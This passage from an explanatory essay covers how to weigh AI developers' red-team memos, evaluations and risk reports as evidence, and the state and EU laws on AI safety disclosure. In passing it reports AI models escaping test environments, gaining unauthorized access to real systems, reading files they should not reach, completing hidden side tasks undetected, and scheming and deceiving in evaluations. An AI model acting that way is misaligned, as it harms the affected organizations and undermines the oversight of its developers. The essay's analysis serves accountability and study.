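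Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no such incident involving Australian government systems. "We haven't found anything like this, and we have looked," said Dave Orr, its head of safeguards. The value of that statement as evidence depends on how thoroughly the company looked.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". That finding comes from the government whose system the agent had entered and concerns OpenAI's conduct. It is not a court's judgment that the company broke a law. In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had done nothing illegal.

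The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One suggestion was a new offense for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models' harmful conduct. Prosecutors might then not have to prove that anyone knew about a particular breach. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

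The government also plans penalties for developers that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. Who is penalized will depend largely on when the reporting period begins. If it begins when an employee discovers the incident, OpenAI would have been at least 29 days late in telling Services Australia, minus any grace period the law allowed. A developer that never read its agents' logs would not be late, because the reporting period would never begin.

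## How to read a red-team memo, a draft evaluation or a risk discussion

AI developer staff who read the logs usually write about what they found. Most documents about a model's dangers are red-team memos, draft evaluations or risk discussions, in which staff consider what might go wrong. People write these for different purposes, so the same alarming sentence may be a finding in one and a guess in another.

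### Red-team memos

A red-team tester picks something the model should not do, tries many ways to make the model do it, and writes up what worked. The memo therefore describes the worst behavior a determined person could provoke in the time available. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see that behavior, because they are not trying to cause it.

Testers also often work with a version of the model that the public never gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that tests for help with chemical and biological weapons generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot. This was a copy saved partway through training that lacked the usual safeguards. Using such a copy is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, since refusals hide the answer, but it would be wrong to quote the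 results as a description of the released product.

A single genuine success in eliciting a behavior shows that the behavior is possible, but even a hundred failed attempts are weaker evidence that it is impossible, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or run out of time.

Testers can also disagree. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone planning an attack, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it about as useful as consulting a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it 0, meaning nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. A memo by any one of them would have misrepresented the group's views. *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but complained that the company relied on the judgment of perhaps fewer than ten experts.

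### Draft evaluations

In an evaluation, staff write the tasks, choose a snapshot of the model, decide how much time and which tools it gets, score its answers and compare the score with a threshold. They can change any of these choices while the report is still a draft.

Anthropic recently updated a virology test to support newer models' settings. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). The difference hardly matters, because both models scored far above the human experts' average of 0.221 on either version. But someone who found only the old scores in a draft might have accused the company of hiding which model knew more virology.

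Anthropic published both sets of scores and applied the update to older models as well as the new one. A revision is more suspect if staff made it after seeing a bad result, applied it only to the model they wanted to release, and so moved that model to the safe side of a threshold.

Draft evaluations can also understate risk. In one test of biological design, Anthropic's human comparison group had two to three hours for the task, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units of text that models process. Outside reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the model may have been capable of a better score.

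A company may change its risk thresholds over time. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to be about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In 2026 the company changed it to whether a model could replace world-leading specialists, and called this a clarification. A model could plausibly meet the first threshold but not the second, so anyone comparing an early memo with a later report has to check which wording each document uses.

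Early warnings can also concern a model that no longer exists. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found so much scheming and deception that it wrote, "we advise against deploying this model". Anthropic published that advice. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that the company did not hire Apollo again to test the final version. The warning does not show that the released model was unsafe, but it was a strong reason to repeat the test.

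### Risk discussions

Staff in a risk discussion are supposed to imagine things that have not happened. If nobody suggests anything alarming, the meeting has not served its purpose.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how easily such a document could be misquoted. In one section, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do things without being noticed. Forty pages later, a list of limitations includes the heading "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". The heading looks like a confession when quoted alone, but in context it is an ordinary admission that the main argument could be mistaken.

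A risk discussion can prove that a company had thought of a danger. That may be enough for notice if the danger was specific, but it does not show that anybody considered it likely. What happened next is often more informative. If someone suggested a danger in January and a colleague tested for it in February, the document is evidence of care. If the same suggestion came up at six meetings and nobody tested it, the discussion begins to count against the company, much like the air-freshener company's missing study.

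### What "treated as" means

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, states that the company treats the model as having "CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 does not reach it.

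"Treat as" describes a decision about safeguards, which the company can make without having settled what the model can do. A plaintiff's lawyer could still present the statement as an admission that Opus 5.5 helps amateurs make weapons. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5.1. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had written of Mythos 5.1 that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and that it had "conservatively treated" previous models as doing so.

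Anthropic has not used these words consistently. It wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" in the summary of the Mythos 5.1 document, but after describing the automated tests, it wrote only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The later statement is a suspicion rather than a finding, so a reader who stopped at the summary would think Anthropic was more certain than it was.

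Anthropic has taken this approach since at least May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of that step as "precautionary and provisional". OpenAI has used both kinds of wording for different models. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, it decided to "treat" a model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, but in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, it reported that a model's test results had met the High threshold. The second statement would be much more useful for proving what OpenAI knew.

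Precaution can leave the record less complete. Anthropic acknowledges that when safeguards are already in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This doesn't make users less safe, but what the model can do may remain unresolved for years. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* suggests setting lower warning levels in advance, each with its own response, so that outsiders can see why a company acted on partial evidence.

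### A worry tested in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the worry behind CB-1, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to work with the ordinary internet and 77 to work with the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. The researchers had the models' filters for dangerous biology questions switched off.

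Over eight weeks, the participants worked with a harmless virus on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

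Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that novices would succeed 27 percent of the time with AI models and 12 percent without. They had good reason to expect a difference, because models were already beating experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. If one of these forecasts had been in a company's files, a lawyer could have presented it as proof that the company knew its model would double a novice's chances. The forecast would have been honest and well informed, but the trial did not confirm it.

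The models may still have helped. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI models and 55 percent without, though this too fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes some harm, no effect and a large benefit.

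The trial was also weaker than its size suggests. So few people finished the core tasks that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers founded. That brings to mind the cigarette companies' research council, but this study had much better safeguards. The researchers registered the design before the participants started work, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

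The result is weak evidence about later models. The trial ended thirteen months before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do. They did not test experts, who can spot a model's mistakes, or ask anyone to obtain materials and set up a laboratory. Participants had only four hours' training in using AI models, and two-fifths of those who had the models never showed them a picture of their work. Anthropic's caution about Opus 5.5 is therefore compatible with the trial, but the company would need newer evidence to present its concern as a finding.

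### How AI papers differ from tobacco papers

One lesson from the older cases applies to reading an AI developer's papers: it matters who received a warning, whether they believed it, and what they or their colleagues then told the public. A head of safety who read that a model had failed a test and then announced that it had passed would be in much the same position as Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris.

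Unlike cigarette companies, which denied their worries, AI developers publish many of theirs. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at completing hidden side tasks without detection. It also said that it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as "low" instead of "very low", and that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. An internal memo that repeated these points would add almost nothing to a charge of concealment. To support that charge, a memo would have to be more specific or more serious than the published version, or concern something the company had removed. The public version of Anthropic's August report has redactions, so such differences could exist.

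The evidence of harm is also different in AI cases. By the time Judge Kessler read the cigarette companies' files, doctors had been counting deaths for half a century, but an AI-assisted biological attack that has not happened has no victims to count. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This shows that Anthropic had notice of possible misuse, but not that anyone would have succeeded or that Claude would have made the difference. The question in such cases is whether the risk was real, and time may never settle it, because a year without a disaster doesn't prove that a warning was mistaken.

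William Farone saw his own job at Philip Morris as an implicit admission of danger. An AI developer admits much less by employing red-teamers, because governments now expect it to test for dangers whether or not it has found any. Its written warnings may be the best evidence that it took care, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone acted on the warnings.

### Six grades of evidence

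It helps to grade an internal paper before arguing about it. The scale below runs from the weakest evidence against a company to the strongest.

| Grade | What the papers contain | What they help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Speculation | Someone imagines a danger | The company had thought of it |
| 2. Hypothesis | Someone gives a reason to expect it and a way to test for it | Notice |
| 3. Single result | One test finds it | Stronger notice, and some evidence that the danger is real |
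| 4. Repeated result | A separate test finds it again | The danger is real, at least under test conditions |
| 5. Accepted result | People with the power to act on the result believe it | Corporate knowledge |
| 6. Contradicted result | One of those people tells the public the opposite, or approves a statement that does | Deception |

A case does not have to pass through every grade in order. Executives sometimes accept, perhaps wrongly, a single result that nobody has repeated. A press officer may also contradict a result that no one senior has seen, which looks more like carelessness than fraud.

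Readers can easily mistake repetition for corroboration. Ten memos that cite the same test count as one result. Instagram's two presentations of its one-in-three figure also count as one, because both apparently drew on the same survey.

"Treated as" is hard to place on the scale, because the people in charge acted on a danger without accepting that it was real. For Opus 5.5, the wording alone supports no more than grade 2, although it records a decision at the top of the company. The test results behind that decision might deserve a higher grade.

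### Seven successes in a hundred attempts

Suppose a developer's safety framework limits the release of any model that breaks into a locked database in 10 percent or more of attempts. In June a tester writes to the head of safety:

> The June 3 snapshot got into the locked records in 7 of 100 attempts, which is just under our limit. I'd like 400 more runs on the release version before anyone signs off.

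Three weeks later the company releases the model. The final report covers the test in two words: "no concern".

The memo reports a single result, which is grade 3. The measured rate of 7 percent is below the 10 percent limit, so the memo does not prove that the model crossed it. But with only 100 attempts, the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 14 percent, so the true rate could be on either side of the limit. A model with a true rate of 10 percent would succeed seven times or fewer in about one out of five such tests.

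The tester's request was therefore reasonable. If the model had succeeded in 28 of the 400 extra attempts, the total would have been 35 out of 500. The success rate would still have been 7 percent, but the interval would have narrowed to 5.1–9.6 percent, entirely below the limit.

Whether the company kept to its framework depends on wording that its drafters may not have thought about. The model passed if the limit applies to the rate measured in the test, but if the company promised to be confident that the true rate was below 10 percent, it didn't have enough evidence to release the model. A body deciding whether a developer had crossed an agreed limit would need to know which was meant, and settling that before the test would be much better.

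A limit on the success rate per attempt may also be the wrong measure. At 7 percent per attempt, someone who can try ten times has about a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The rate may change over time, too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models on biology, found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) includes a chart in which one Anthropic model goes from answering about 37 percent of harmless biology prompts to about 57 percent in early November.

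To colleagues who knew the limit, "no concern" might simply have meant "passed". A member of the public would probably think the model had never, or hardly ever, got into the database. An accurate sentence would have been hardly longer: "The model succeeded in 7 of 100 attempts, below our limit of 10 percent, but the true rate could be higher." "No concern" is misleading, but the memo and the report together do not show that anybody meant it to be. They would reach grade 6 only if whoever approved the report had read the memo and believed that the model was a concern.

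### Further records to ask for

Five kinds of record could move this case up or down the scale:

- **Test logs.** These would show whether the seven successes were real break-ins or scoring mistakes, and whether the team had made other attempts that it left out. Logs can also contain things nobody has noticed. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company describes how it went back through old test transcripts in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. It found three occasions on which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.
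- **Version history.** An earlier draft of the report might have read "7 of 100, close to our limit". The history would show who replaced that with "no concern", and when. Outside testers' reports need the same check. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, drafted a summary of its tests of Opus 5.5, which Anthropic could then review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed the arrangement, but only the drafts could show whether the edits mattered. Some changes come after publication. In February 2026, in a list of corrections to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company changed its description of a commitment covering "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". It explained that this matched the original promise, which anyone can check.
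- **Author and recipients.** A memo from the person who designed the test is worth more than one from a colleague who heard about it at lunch. If the head of safety never opened the message, it is poor evidence of what she believed, though good evidence of how the company handled warnings.
- **Dissent.** Another tester might have replied that all seven successes used a flaw in the test that real databases don't have. The third chemist's score of 0 for Mythos 5.1 is the sort of disagreement that a fair selection of papers would include.
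- **The decision taken.** If the company fixed the weakness and the release version then failed in all 400 extra attempts, "no concern" would be fair and the memo would be evidence of a system that worked. If the head of safety refused the extra attempts because the launch date was fixed, the same memo would support a charge of reckless disregard.

### Public statements the law now requires

A paper can help prove deception only if there is a public statement to compare it with. Until recently, AI developers could largely choose which statements to make, but laws in three American states and the European Union now require some statements.

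| Law | What large developers publish | What they send to officials | Who can see internal papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, and risk assessments with each new model | Serious incidents within 15 days, and regular assessments of risks from internal use | The attorney general, through a lawsuit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, in summary | Serious incidents within 72 hours, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | The attorney general, through a lawsuit |
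| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus the results of a yearly audit | Serious incidents within 72 hours, and the audit report | An independent auditor from 2028, and the attorney general through a lawsuit |
| The EU's AI Act | Little about safety tests | Serious incidents, and test records on request | The European Commission |

The RAISE Act is typical of the American laws. Its final wording, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework that explains how it sets and applies its thresholds. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outsiders took part. It can do this in a system card. California's requirements are similar, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure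 Law* (2025). Because the New York law requires only summaries, the developer in the example might not have to publish the figure of 7 in 100.

These duties concern "catastrophic risk". In New York, that means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single qualifying incident. Qualifying incidents include expert-level help with weapons, crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Statements about how ChatGPT handles suicidal teenagers would fall outside this definition, so Adam Raine's parents could not have used it. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, so the law already includes a version of the argument cigarette companies had to make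 in court, that the information was already public.

#### What counts as a false statement

California and New York both forbid "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own frameworks. Both states exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. California's legislators added that exemption late and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

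The exemption requires a statement to be both made in good faith and reasonable, and internal papers bear on each condition differently. Good faith depends on what the speaker believed, so the important papers are those the speaker read or wrote. Reasonableness also depends on what the speaker could have found out. If an executive honestly wrote "no concern" without asking for the test results, the tester's memo could still help show that the statement was unreasonable, and the state would not have to prove a specific intent to deceive.

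A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that companies will respond to the law by avoiding the subject of catastrophic risk. They can avoid it in interviews, but not in the reports the law requires.

New York can also penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, even if it has said nothing false. In the example, the attorney general might not need to argue about "no concern" if the framework required confidence that the rate was below 10 percent. Developers write their own frameworks, though, and one with vague thresholds is harder to break. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small for companies of this size. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

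#### Reporting and audits

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a company from delaying its report by declining to reach a conclusion. However, evidence in logs that nobody has opened does not start the 72 hours. A model's deception of its developer also does not count as an incident if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception, so developers do not have to report most red-team findings to the state as incidents.

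The Act does not expressly allow any official to demand red-team memos or drafts. A developer that redacts a document it has to publish must keep the full text for five years, but this rule does not cover the logs and messages behind the document. Employees are another possible source. California and Illinois protect staff who report dangers, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final New York law omitted such protections.

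Illinois has gone furthest toward independent checking. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft, a technology supplier, adds in its summary of the law that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must become public within 30 days. An auditor would almost certainly have to read internal papers to assess internal controls, and would have good reason to ask why nobody carried out the 400 extra attempts. But compliance is a narrower question than safety, so a developer could faithfully run a poor test and still pass the audit.

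The European Union relies more on its regulator than on publication. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. Article 91 allows the European Commission to request that documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission could therefore request the memo about the locked records without suing or waiting for a leak.

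Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that sent the Commission the "no concern" report but left out the memo would risk a fine for an incomplete answer, even if everything in the report were defensible.
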